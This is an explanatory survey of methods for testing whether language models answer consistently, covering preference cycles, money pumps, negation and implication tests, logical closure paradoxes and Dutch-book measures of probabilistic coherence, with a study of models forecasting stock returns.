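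A transitive ranking may not carry over to other settings or predict what motivates a model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the setting in which a model is deployed shifts its preferences far more than rewording or reordering the options, so the setting, like the prompt format, should stay constant within a triple. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities predicted more than 85% of held-out choices for every model and subject, but promising a model an outcome it ranked highly did not reliably make it work harder.

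Transitivity is also one of the four axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. *Independence* requires that a preference for A over B still hold when both are mixed with the same chance of some other prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

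In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four axioms on several families of models. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, which agrees with the results of Ajayi and colleagues. Step-by-step reasoning increased GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, but these results suggest that it may not do so in models trained to reason.

### The money pump

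The best-known argument for transitivity is that cyclic preferences can cost money. Suppose a shopping agent prefers laptop A to B, B to C, and C to A, and cares enough about each difference to pay a dollar for it (own example). It owns A, and a seller offers three trades:

1. The agent gives up A and a dollar for C.
2. It gives up C and a dollar for B.
3. It gives up B and a dollar for A.

The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it gets. At the end it owns A again but has lost three dollars, and the seller can repeat the same trades, which are called a *money pump*. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chadwick and colleagues built money pumps against language models in 2025, and describes indices that measure how much money an adversary could extract from a set of inconsistent choices.

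An agent that foresees the whole sequence of trades can refuse one and keep its money. But refusing means turning down something it prefers, so the agent avoids the loss only by no longer acting on each preference separately. A model that handles each offer in a new session can't use this strategy because it doesn't know about the earlier trades.

An LLM judge's intransitive comparisons affect the people or systems it ranks. Many benchmarks rank models by how often they beat one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the opponent in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Pokharel and colleagues raise a similar concern about patients and homeless households, whose place in a queue may depend on how a program resolves cycles in the judge's comparisons.

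### Is transitivity always required?

A judge can produce a cycle by following a sensible rule. Suppose it prefers the more accurate of two answers, unless their accuracy differs by one point or less, in which case it prefers the clearer one (own example):

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 8 |

A language model comparing three replies can produce a cycle by preferring B to A and C to B for clarity, but A to C for accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that hidden criteria like these cause some of the cycles among replies of similar quality.

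One reply is that the rule ignores losses that add up. Going from A to B and then to C loses two points of accuracy, which is enough to decide a comparison under the rule. A judge that added the two scores would give each answer 14 points, a three-way tie. Still, the cycle here means that the rule can't identify a best answer among the three, not that the judge misread one.

Some differences are also too small to notice. Someone may be unable to taste a one-gram difference in sugar between two cups of coffee but able to taste a two-gram difference. As with essays whose close scores count as ties, this violates transitivity for ties, but it can't create a cycle of wins. If A exceeds B by a noticeable amount and B exceeds C by a noticeable amount, A exceeds C by even more.

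A test that forbids ties can produce cycles through guessing alone. Suppose A and B are too close to distinguish, as are B and C, but C is noticeably better than A. If the model guesses on the two close pairs, it produces a cycle a quarter of the time (own derivation). A tester can detect such guesses by repeating the questions, because the answers to close pairs should vary while the others stay the same.

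The most fundamental objection concerns options that can't be ranked. Suppose someone has no preference between saving a historic library and saving a forest. Saving a slightly larger forest would be better than saving the original one, but the person may still have no preference between the larger forest and the library. If so, the library and the original forest are incomparable rather than equally good, because if they were equally good, any improvement to the forest would make it the better option.

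If a model with such values has to pick one option, it might choose the forest over the library, the library over the larger forest, and the larger forest over the smaller one. These choices form a cycle, but only the last one expresses a preference. The pattern is the same as in the test by Ajayi and colleagues, so some of the failures they found could come from missing preferences rather than contradictory ones. Letting the model answer "neither is better" would help separate the two cases, as long as it doesn't use this answer to avoid difficult comparisons.

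Defenders of the axioms can respond that an agent should be able to compare everything. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Gustafsson's defense is the most extensive of this kind. It first uses a money pump to argue for completeness, then relies on completeness to argue for transitivity, so someone who rejects completeness can also resist this argument for transitivity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that rationality doesn't require agents to maximize expected utility.

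Whether a cycle is a fault depends on the question. If a hospital defines urgency by a numbered scale, three patients at different levels have one correct order, so a model that puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A has made at least one mistake. Moral choices may have no such scale. Wasson and colleagues point out that a model serving many users might reasonably draw on several moral rankings, while one that works under a fixed protocol should apply a single ranking. The mixture test suits a model meant to reflect several rankings better than a count of cyclic triples does.

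## Testing claims for negation and implication

Contradictory answers about facts always include a mistake, unlike a cycle among moral choices, which may contain none. For example, if a model answers yes to both "Is the bridge closed?" and "Is it false that the bridge is closed?", one of the answers is wrong.

To test negation, the tester asks about a claim and its negation in separate sessions, and records a violation if the two answers are the same. To test implication, the tester asks about P, "if P, then Q" and Q. Of the eight possible patterns of yes and no answers, the only violation is yes to P, yes to "if P, then Q" and no to Q.

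### Passing by denying the premises

A model that answers "no" to everything passes every implication test, because it never accepts the premises (the "if" part of an "if ... then" requirement). Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*. To correct for it, the tester can calculate the violation rate using only the tuples whose premises the model accepted.

Three models that ignore the questions show what each rate can detect (own example):

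| Model | Negation violations | Implication violations, all tuples | Implication violations, premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 100% | 0% | No such tuples |
| Always says yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |

The last column identifies the model that always says no, but the model that always says yes still gets a perfect score. The negation test detects both models, so neither test is enough alone.

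The two implication rates can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 tuples. The first accepts the premises of 900 and breaks the rule in 45 of them. The second accepts the premises of only 100 and breaks the rule in 30. The second model has a lower violation rate over all tuples (3% against 4.5%) but a higher rate among tuples whose premises it accepts (30% against 5%).

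Li, Gupta, Mehta and Srikumar already reported both kinds of rate in 2019, for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The corrected rate can also mislead, because each model's answers determine which tuples count. A cautious model might score well by accepting only premises about familiar subjects, where the conclusions are easy too. To compare two models fairly, a tester can use only the tuples whose premises both models accept, and should report how many there are.

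### Wording the negation

A model can give inconsistent answers to a question and its negation for reasons unrelated to its factual knowledge. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?". The survey also describes BeliefBank, a 2021 system that stored a model's answers and flipped those that clashed with others.

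If the second answer had been "yes", it could have meant "yes, it is one" or "yes, it is not one". Speakers of different languages tend toward different readings. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found the same pattern in language models. For one family of negative questions, "yes" affirmed the term named in the question in 97% of English cases on average, but in only 21% of Chinese ones. It works out what "yes" meant from the full sentence that the model gives with it.

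A tester can also negate a question without the word "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) mostly negates questions by changing an adjective, for example from "Is it true that ...?" to "Is it false that ...?". It warns that "Is it not correct that ...?" can sound like an invitation to agree, which matters for models that tend to please the user.

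Two "no" answers can be reasonable when a claim has no clear truth value. If half the windows in a house are open, "The windows are open" sounds wrong, but so does "The windows are not open". *Neither True nor False* (2026) tested small chat models on such opposed plural claims. With one of its prompts, Llama 3.1 8B never accepted both claims but declined to accept either in 92% of cases. It could have answered "neither" to both, but did so in only 2%. A tester who counted all those double rejections as contradictions would get a very high violation rate from sentences that are only vague about how many windows they cover. "Are all the windows open?" and "Is at least one window not open?" are proper negations of each other.

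Open-ended questions need a different check, because their answers are names or descriptions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines whether a model gives the same answer to a question and its negated version. Giving the same answer suggests that the model overlooked the negation. A model would fail if it named Paris both as a city in France and as a city outside France (own example). Two people who judged such pairs agreed about 95% of the time, so graders can apply this criterion fairly reliably.

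### Constraints weighted by token probabilities

The tests so far use the model's chosen answers. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues instead use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. They tested base models, which are trained to predict the next token of a text but not trained further as assistants. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "A golden retriever is a", and read off the probability that the next token is "dog".

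This probability can be low even if "dog" is a good continuation, because many other words would fit too. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply the odds of the token by an estimate of the number of plausible continuations. They calculate this estimate from the *entropy* of the most probable tokens, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread among them. They interpret the result, the *event probability*, as the probability that the token is an acceptable continuation.

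In the paper's example, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.55% after "A computer is not an", where there are about 53 plausible continuations. After "A computer is an", the figures are 0.003% and 61. The paper's formula then gives event probabilities of about 23% and 0.2% (own calculation). The paper reports 58% and 0.1%, which don't follow from the stated numbers, but in both cases the probability is much higher after the negated phrase.

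The next step combines the event probabilities of several claims. For every assignment of true and false to the claims, the method multiplies the matching probabilities as if the claims were independent. It then adds up the results for the assignments that satisfy the rule. For two premises with event probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a conclusion with p₃, only one assignment breaks the rule, so the probability of satisfying it is

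$$1-p_1\,p_2\,(1-p_3).$$

Some rules are easy to satisfy by chance. If every event has a probability of 50%, all eight assignments are equally likely, and seven of them satisfy an implication with two premises, so its chance level is 7/8. The chance level is 3/4 for an implication with one premise and 1/2 for negation, where exactly one of the two claims must be true. A tuple counts as consistent if its satisfaction probability is above the chance level for its rule.

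Richardson and colleagues took facts from two knowledge graphs and turned them into sentences. GPT-5o-mini then removed tuples with errors, ambiguous words or obscure subjects. Two people checked a sample and found at least 88% of the accepted tuples correct for every rule. The table shows the share of tuples that counted as consistent for the smallest and largest model of each family:

| Model | Negation | Implication, one premise | Transitivity, two premises |
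|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18.5% | 79.7% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.2% | 45.2% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% | 68.7% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.2% | 82.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.9% | 64.1% | 56.4% |

"Transitivity" here concerns categories, as in the chain from golden retriever to dog to mammal, and not preferences.

All 12 models scored between about 16% and 23% on negation. The formula for this rule exceeds 1/2 exactly when one event probability is above 50% and the other is below it (own derivation). So in roughly four out of five tuples, the model either accepted the same word as a continuation both with and without "not" or rejected it both times, whereas coin flips would do so in half the tuples.

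The low negation scores fit earlier findings about base models. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that base models of that time produced similar outputs whether or not a prompt contained a negation, and that larger models were less sensitive to negation. But a base model's low score is weak evidence of how an assistant built on it would answer. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) found that base models tend to complete invalid arguments with the expected conclusion, much as they complete valid ones. It argues that both completions come from patterns in language, regardless of whether the argument is valid.

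### Do larger models become less consistent?

Most strikingly, the two implication scores fall as models grow. Gemma's transitivity score drops from 81% to 40%. Researchers call this pattern *inverse scaling*. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and their examples support this warning.

One tuple concerns the cat flea, under its Latin name, *Ctenocephalides felis*. If it is a type of flea, it is a type of insect. The smallest Gemma model gives "flea" an event probability of 7% and "insect" 78%, so it passes, but vacuously, because it doesn't identify the species as a flea. The largest gives "flea" 83% and "insect" 3%, so it fails badly.

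Richardson and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that requires the model to accept every fact in the tuple, so denying a premise no longer helps. Gemma's transitivity scores no longer decline with size and are 41%, 39%, 48% and 45% from the smallest model to the largest. Qwen's smallest and largest models both score about 59%. Only Llama's score still declines, from 65% to 51%. The stricter score measures accuracy as well as consistency, but it shows that vacuous satisfaction accounts for much of the original pattern.

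The large model's 3% for "insect" has another possible explanation. "Flea" and "insect" compete for the same position in the sentence, so a model that gives the precise word a high probability has little left for the general one. The adjustment for plausible continuations is meant to correct for this, but it fails when the model is confident. Suppose a model gives "flea" 97% and "insect" 2%. The set of most probable tokens then contains only "flea", so its entropy is zero and the adjustment changes nothing. The satisfaction probability is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 5%, even if the model would always answer yes when asked whether the animal is an insect (own example).

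A direct question such as "Is it an insect?" avoids this competition, because its answer doesn't have to compete with "flea". *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes measuring a model's confidence in a claim by the probability that it responds with some form of assent, such as "yes". The probabilities of assent and dissent need not add up to 1, because the model might give some other response.

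The chance threshold causes a separate problem for rules with two premises. Suppose a model gives each premise 90% and the conclusion 81%. These numbers are coherent. If the premises are independent, both are true with 81% probability, and the conclusion might be true only in those cases. Yet the satisfaction probability is

$$1-0.9\times0.9\times(1-0.81)\approx0.846,$$

which is below 0.875, so the tuple counts as a failure (own calculation). The formula treats the conclusion as independent of its premises, and therefore gives a 15% probability to a combination that logic rules out.

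The opposite error also occurs, where incoherent probabilities pass the test. If a model gives two premises 95% each and the conclusion 88%, the satisfaction probability is about 0.892 and the tuple passes. But two premises at 95% require at least 90% for the conclusion (own calculation).

Gemma's average event probabilities suggest that the first error could affect many tuples (own calculation from the averages that Richardson and colleagues report):

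| Model | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | Lowest coherent conclusion | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 48% | 64% | 64% | 12% | 0.889 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 72% | 40% | 36% | 0.724 |

Both rows are coherent, but only the first would pass. Individual tuples can differ a lot from these averages, so the table doesn't show how many of the large model's failures were coherent. Still, the drop from 81% to 40% doesn't measure how much consistency declined.

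For an implication with one premise, coherence requires the conclusion to be at least as probable as the premise. Every pair of probabilities that meets this condition also passes the test with the threshold, except when both are exactly 50% (own derivation). Gemma's decline from 80% to 45% on this rule therefore reflects a real change in the event probabilities. The largest model gives the conclusion a higher probability than the premise in 30% of tuples, compared with 65% for the smallest. This may be because larger models prefer precise words, rather than because they deny what those words imply.

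Richardson and colleagues defend the independence assumption as a deliberate choice, because each event probability comes from a separate query. This makes sense if the probabilities describe sampled answers. A model that says yes to each premise 90% of the time and to the conclusion 81% of the time, in separate sessions, will produce a violation about 15% of the time, slightly more often than a coin-flipping model. But it accepts both premises far more often, and when it does, it denies the conclusion 19% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin-flipping model (own calculation). The violation rate among cases where the model accepts both premises is therefore the more sensible comparison here too.

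### Chat and reasoning models

Recent chat models handle a single negation much better. In Gu and Chen's tests, seven configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered both a question and its negated version correctly in 92% to 99% of families. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 16% to 23% above, which come from sentence completions.

Stacked negations are harder. One question negates the claim that cats are mammals three times, so the correct answer is no. GPT-5.4 answered all five versions correctly in only half of the families with nested negation. Allowing it to reason before answering raised this to 94%, but its overall score stayed the same:

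| Type of question | GPT-5.4 without reasoning | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Several steps of inference | 100% | 100% |
| "All" and "some" | 92% | 20% |
| Overall | 86.6% | 86.6% |

The collapse on "all" and "some" came entirely from abstentions. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of these 250 questions and got the other 131 right, so no two definite answers in this category contradicted each other (own derivation). A tester who left out abstentions would report a violation rate of 0%, while one who counted incomplete families as failures would report 80%.

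The wording of a conditional can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Gu and Chen rephrased some questions as the *contrapositive*, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the contrapositive correctly in 72% of cases without reasoning and 95% with reasoning. Putting the question in the passive voice, which does not change the logic, caused almost no errors with or without reasoning.

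*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested whether open-weight models recognize inconsistent statements within a single prompt, which is a different skill from avoiding contradictions. Five small models trained to follow instructions never did, and two larger ones, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, almost never did. Reasoning models did better, with GPT-OSS 20B succeeding in 73% of trials, DeepSeek-R1 14B in 53% and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus in 48%. Failure to recognize contradictions may be one reason why including earlier answers in a prompt doesn't guarantee consistency.

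Some apparent violations come from rules that have exceptions. Suppose a model agrees that birds fly and that a penguin is a bird, but denies that a penguin flies. All three answers are right, because "birds fly" is a *generic*, a general statement that tolerates exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on reasoning with generics. Most models either treated generics as covering every case or didn't distinguish conclusions that follow strictly from those that normally hold. A tester who intends a rule without exceptions should therefore write "every bird flies", and expect the model to reject that statement.

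### Is closure a fair demand?

These tests assume *closure under implication*, the principle that whoever accepts some claims should accept whatever follows from them. This seems obvious for claims held with certainty, but a "yes" often expresses high confidence rather than certainty, and small doubts about many premises can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. If someone assigns a probability of 95% to each of ten claims, the ten uncertainties of 5% add up to 50%, so the probability that all ten claims are true is at least 50%.

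If ten claims are each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true can be exactly 50%. Suppose there are 20 equally likely situations, and the first claim is false only in situation 1, the second only in situation 2, and so on up to the tenth. Each claim holds in 19 of the 20 situations, but all ten hold together only in situations 11 to 20 (own example). If the ten claims are independent, the probability is about 60%.

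Suppose a model accepts every claim to which it assigns a probability of at least 95%. Epistemologists call the view behind this policy the *Lockean thesis*. *The Lockean Thesis* (Silva, 2024) examines this view and the paradoxes below. The model accepts the ten claims but not their conjunction, so it breaks closure even though its probabilities are coherent.

Short arguments have the same problem when a model must say yes or no. If it says yes to anything above 50%, it can accept two premises at 70% each and deny their conclusion at 40%. To rule out such a denial, the threshold for accepting premises would have to rise to 75%, or to 95% in an argument with ten premises (own derivation).

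Kyburg turned this observation into the *lottery paradox* in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* presents it with 100 tickets, exactly one winner, and a rule that permits belief in anything at least 99% likely:

1. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose.
2. If it is rational to believe several claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction. So it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose.
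3. It is also rational to believe that one ticket will win, which contradicts the second step.

In Makinson's *preface paradox* (1965), an author has carefully checked every statement in a long book and believes each one. But other careful authors have made mistakes, so the author writes in the preface that the book surely contains some. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. The paradox doesn't depend on a numerical threshold for belief. A model is inconsistent in the same way if it affirms every claim in a long report and then predicts that the report contains an error.

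### Replies to the paradoxes

Kyburg rejects the second step, holding that it can be rational to have beliefs that can't all be true, as long as no single belief is a contradiction. In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), Kyburg would answer "no" when asked whether a particular ticket will win, but "I don't know" when asked whether two particular tickets will both lose, and would then state the probability. A test that offers "unknown" as an answer lets a model answer in the same way.

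Critics object that this tolerance goes too far. People revise their beliefs when they discover that a few of them conflict, which would be pointless if inconsistency were harmless. One answer is that each claim in an inconsistent set of hundreds is still well supported, whereas an inconsistency among three claims gives serious reason to doubt at least one of them. This favors testing small tuples over requiring thousands of answers to be consistent.

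Sorensen raises a harder case, in which a logic student has to pick 100 truths from a list that contains only logical truths and contradictions. The student believes each of the 100 answers, but also believes that at least one is wrong. If an answer is wrong, the student believes a contradiction, because every false statement on the list is a contradiction. If none is wrong, "at least one of these is false" is a contradiction. So tolerating inconsistent sets of beliefs seems to lead to believing contradictions.

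Other epistemologists keep closure and reject the first step. Lehrer and Pollock hold that nobody should believe that a particular ticket in a fair lottery will lose, however small its chance of winning. Pollock treats the preface paradox differently. In *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013), Kyburg replies that many real lotteries have independent tickets, so the lottery paradox arises even without the dependence between tickets that was supposed to distinguish it from the preface.

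Spohn's *ranking theory* shows that a system of belief can be closed and still come in degrees. It gives each possibility a whole number for how strongly a person disbelieves it, with 0 for no disbelief. A group of possibilities gets the lowest number among its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the resulting beliefs are always consistent and closed.

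In a fair lottery, all tickets get the same rank, and because one of them must win, that rank is 0. So under this theory, one can't believe that any particular ticket will lose (own derivation). This avoids the paradox, but it means that even a 99.9999% chance of losing isn't enough for belief. A model that followed this theory would have to answer "unknown" to many questions where users expect a plain "no".

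Jeffrey took the most radical position, that degrees of belief can replace yes-or-no belief entirely. On this view, closure is no longer a separate requirement, and we only need to test whether the probabilities are coherent.

### The form of closure that survives

Closure with a single premise avoids both paradoxes, because small doubts can't add up across premises when there is only one. If one claim implies another, the second is true in every case where the first is, so it must be at least as probable. Anyone who accepts all claims above a fixed probability threshold must therefore accept the second claim if they accept the first.

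A tester can turn an argument with several premises into this form by asking about the premises together. For the bus, the first question is "Is it true both that the bridge is closed and that the bus takes a detour whenever the bridge is closed?", and the second is "Is the bus taking a detour?". Answering yes and then no is a violation even for a model that accepts any likely statement, and k falls from 3 to 2 (own derivation). The tester can separately measure how often the model accepts each premise but not the conjunction. With ten premises, this may just reflect doubts about the individual premises adding up.

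Closure is also a fair requirement when the prompt tells the model to take the premises as given. The premises then have no uncertainty, and neither does anything that follows from them, so the paradoxes don't justify wrong answers. Many of Gu and Chen's questions have this form, including one that gives a rule about rain and wet ground, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet.

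With a single premise, the remaining risk is that the model's threshold changes between questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) told models how probable an event had to be before they should act on it, and inferred from their choices which thresholds they used. Of the three models shown in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed ones. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described the same decision as placing a bet. If such a model accepts a premise in a casual question and denies its consequence in a question about a bet, its confidence in the two claims may still be coherent. Framing and stakes, like the prompt format, should therefore stay the same within a tuple.

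## Testing probabilities for coherence

A model that states probabilities doesn't need a threshold for saying "yes", but its probabilities still have to be coherent, meaning that a single distribution could have produced them all. A tester can check a whole set of claims at once by treating each probability as the price of a bet on that claim. The probabilities are incoherent if some combination of these bets guarantees a profit no matter which claims are true.

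### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. For someone who gives the claim a probability of 51%, a fair price for the ticket is 51 cents, whether they are buying or selling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent who gives 51% to a claim and also 51% to its negation. The agent pays $1.02 for the two tickets, but exactly one pays $1, so the agent loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*. If both probabilities were 49%, a bettor could buy both tickets from the agent for 98 cents and collect $1.

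Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the probabilities assigned to any finite set of claims with known logical relations are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. This result is known as *De Finetti's theorem*.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* uses expected values to show why nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against coherent probabilities. If all the prices come from one distribution, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so no such combination exists.

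The converse, that incoherent probabilities always allow a Dutch book, follows from geometry. The probabilities of n claims are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and the coherent points form a convex set. If a model's point lies outside this set, a flat surface separates the point from the set. The vector perpendicular to that surface has one component for each claim, and these components are the stakes of a Dutch book.

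Andrews argues that because the theorem works in both directions, a model that passes this check can't fail any other coherence test on the same answers. Passing a list of rules doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of A, B and C, and 0% to each of "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C" (own example). Each pair passes the "and" rule. But if no two of the claims can be true together, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 150%. Any five of the six answers are coherent, so the contradiction appears only when all six are checked together.

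The check also doesn't require knowing which outcome occurs, because a Dutch book has to make money in every possible outcome.

### The largest guaranteed profit

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model states for claim i. The bettor buys bᵢ tickets on claim i, or sells them if bᵢ is negative. The tester lists the finest outcomes and sets Mᵢⱼ to 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and to 0 if it is false. The guaranteed profit is

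$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's profit if outcome j occurs. The minimum is the profit in the worst outcome, and the bettor chooses stakes to make it as large as possible. Doubling every stake would double the profit, so the formula limits the total stake to 1. Finding the best stakes is a *linear program*, a problem in which both the goal and the limits are linear, and standard software solves it quickly.

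In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model forecasts a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations:

| Return | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buy 1/3 of a ticket |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buy 1/3 of a ticket |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sell 1/3 of a ticket |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to its 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.7833/3 for bets on the narrow ranges and receives 0.8167/3 for selling a bet on the wide one, a gain of about 0.011. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects 1/3 on one narrow range and owes 1/3 on the wide one. If it falls outside, no bet pays out, so the bettor keeps the 0.011 either way.

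The guaranteed profit is also the set's distance from coherence, which is the smallest number d such that changing each probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent. In the example, raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.011 and lowering that of the wide range by the same amount removes the contradiction. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, credits this equivalence to earlier work by Schervish and colleagues and by De Bona and Finger.

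Large sets of claims can make the program too big to solve. If each day's return can fall in one of four ranges, four days have 256 finest outcomes, and each additional unrelated claim doubles the number. Checking coherence is NP-complete in general. Dragonevskiy therefore defines bettors who may bet on at most k logically related claims at a time. For a fixed k the check is fast, but it can miss contradictions that appear only when more than k answers are combined, such as the six-answer example above. For a single day's return, four answers are always enough to reveal a contradiction if there is one, by the bound from Helly's theorem.

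### A logarithmic measure

Paleka and colleagues also measure a guaranteed profit, but their prices change as the bettor trades. A trader who moves the price of a claim from q to p earns log(p/q) if the claim is true and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it is false. The violation score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee by moving all the prices in a tuple to consistent values. For a claim P and its negation, it is

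$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{f(P)\,(1-f(\text{not }P))}+\sqrt{(1-f(P))\,f(\text{not }P)}\right),$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The two measures disagree about pairs that miss 100% by the same amount (own calculation):

| Claim, negation | Linear score | Logarithmic score | Prices after the trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 60% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 45%, 55% |
| 89%, 1% | 0.05 | 0.057 | 97%, 3% |

Changing each answer by five points would make either pair coherent, so the linear scores are equal. The logarithmic score is stricter near 0% and 100%, where ten points change the odds more. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, and the first pair scores about 0.01.

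The logarithmic measure suits forecasts in which small probabilities matter, such as whether a dam will fail. A risk of 6% instead of 1% could justify an evacuation, while 55% instead of 50% would rarely change a decision. The scores also have a common unit, so a tester can average them over different rules. However, a model that gives 100% to both a claim and its negation gets an infinite score, so a single pair can dominate the average (own derivation). The scores for most rules also have no simple formula, and Paleka and colleagues had to calculate them numerically.

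The linear measure suits large sets of connected claims because one program covers all of them and the result is easy to interpret. A score of 0.05 means that any coherent forecast differs from the model's by at least five percentage points on at least one claim. But the score reflects only the worst contradiction, so ten separate contradictions of the same size count no more than one. The same gap also scores lower when it involves more answers. A ten-point gap scores 0.05 in the negation rule, which has two answers, but 0.025 in the "and-or" rule, which has four (own derivation).

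### Fifteen models forecast stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear measure to 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date between August and December 2025. The models saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with borders at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Andrews and Sarkar asked about every combination of ranges that is neither impossible nor certain, which gives 14 questions, each asked in a separate session.

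The 15 models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from 2026, and Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 3.2, both from 2025. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with 0.1994. Making its forecasts coherent would have required changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points on average. All the 2026 models fell between these two.

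Even GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities that allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. The models reported probabilities to four decimal places, so rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005.

Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores ranging from 0.1966 to 0.2157. One reason is that daily stock returns are hard to predict. If the four ranges had true probabilities of 12%, 38%, 38% and 12%, a forecaster who knew them would still have an expected Brier score of about 0.195 (own calculation). Another reason is that the Brier score squares errors, so a forecast ten percentage points from the true probability adds only 0.01 to the expected score. The narrow range therefore doesn't mean that the models' probabilities were almost equally good.

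The rankings of the models by coherence and by Brier score were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence separated the models more clearly, since 101 of the 105 pairs differed reliably in coherence and only 32 in Brier score. The training data of some newer models may have included the actual returns, which could have improved their Brier scores. This doesn't undermine the coherence scores, because forecasts based on a correctly memorized outcome would be coherent.

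### How the questions affect coherence

The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Questions that link two events made its forecasts less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and added questions about both together, the average profit rose by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Some increase is expected, because a bettor can ignore the additional questions and so never profits less from having them.

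They therefore also compared sets of eight questions. A linked set asked about one range for stock A combined with each of the four ranges for stock B. These four probabilities must add up to the probability of A's range. A dispersed set also contained four combined events, but spread them over A's four ranges, so they didn't form such a sum. The linked sets had a higher profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 in a similar test with two days, so asking more questions doesn't fully explain the additional incoherence.

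Putting all 14 questions about one stock in a single prompt reduced the incoherence to about the size of rounding errors. The model can evidently give coherent probabilities when given all the questions together, but it doesn't when asked them one at a time. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced the incoherence, while pairing less closely related events increased it.

Averaging up to five answers to each question reduced the incoherence only a little, because 95% of the questions got the same answer all five times.

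Irrelevant remarks reduced coherence the most. The team added short user notes to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes increased incoherence, some of them about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%.

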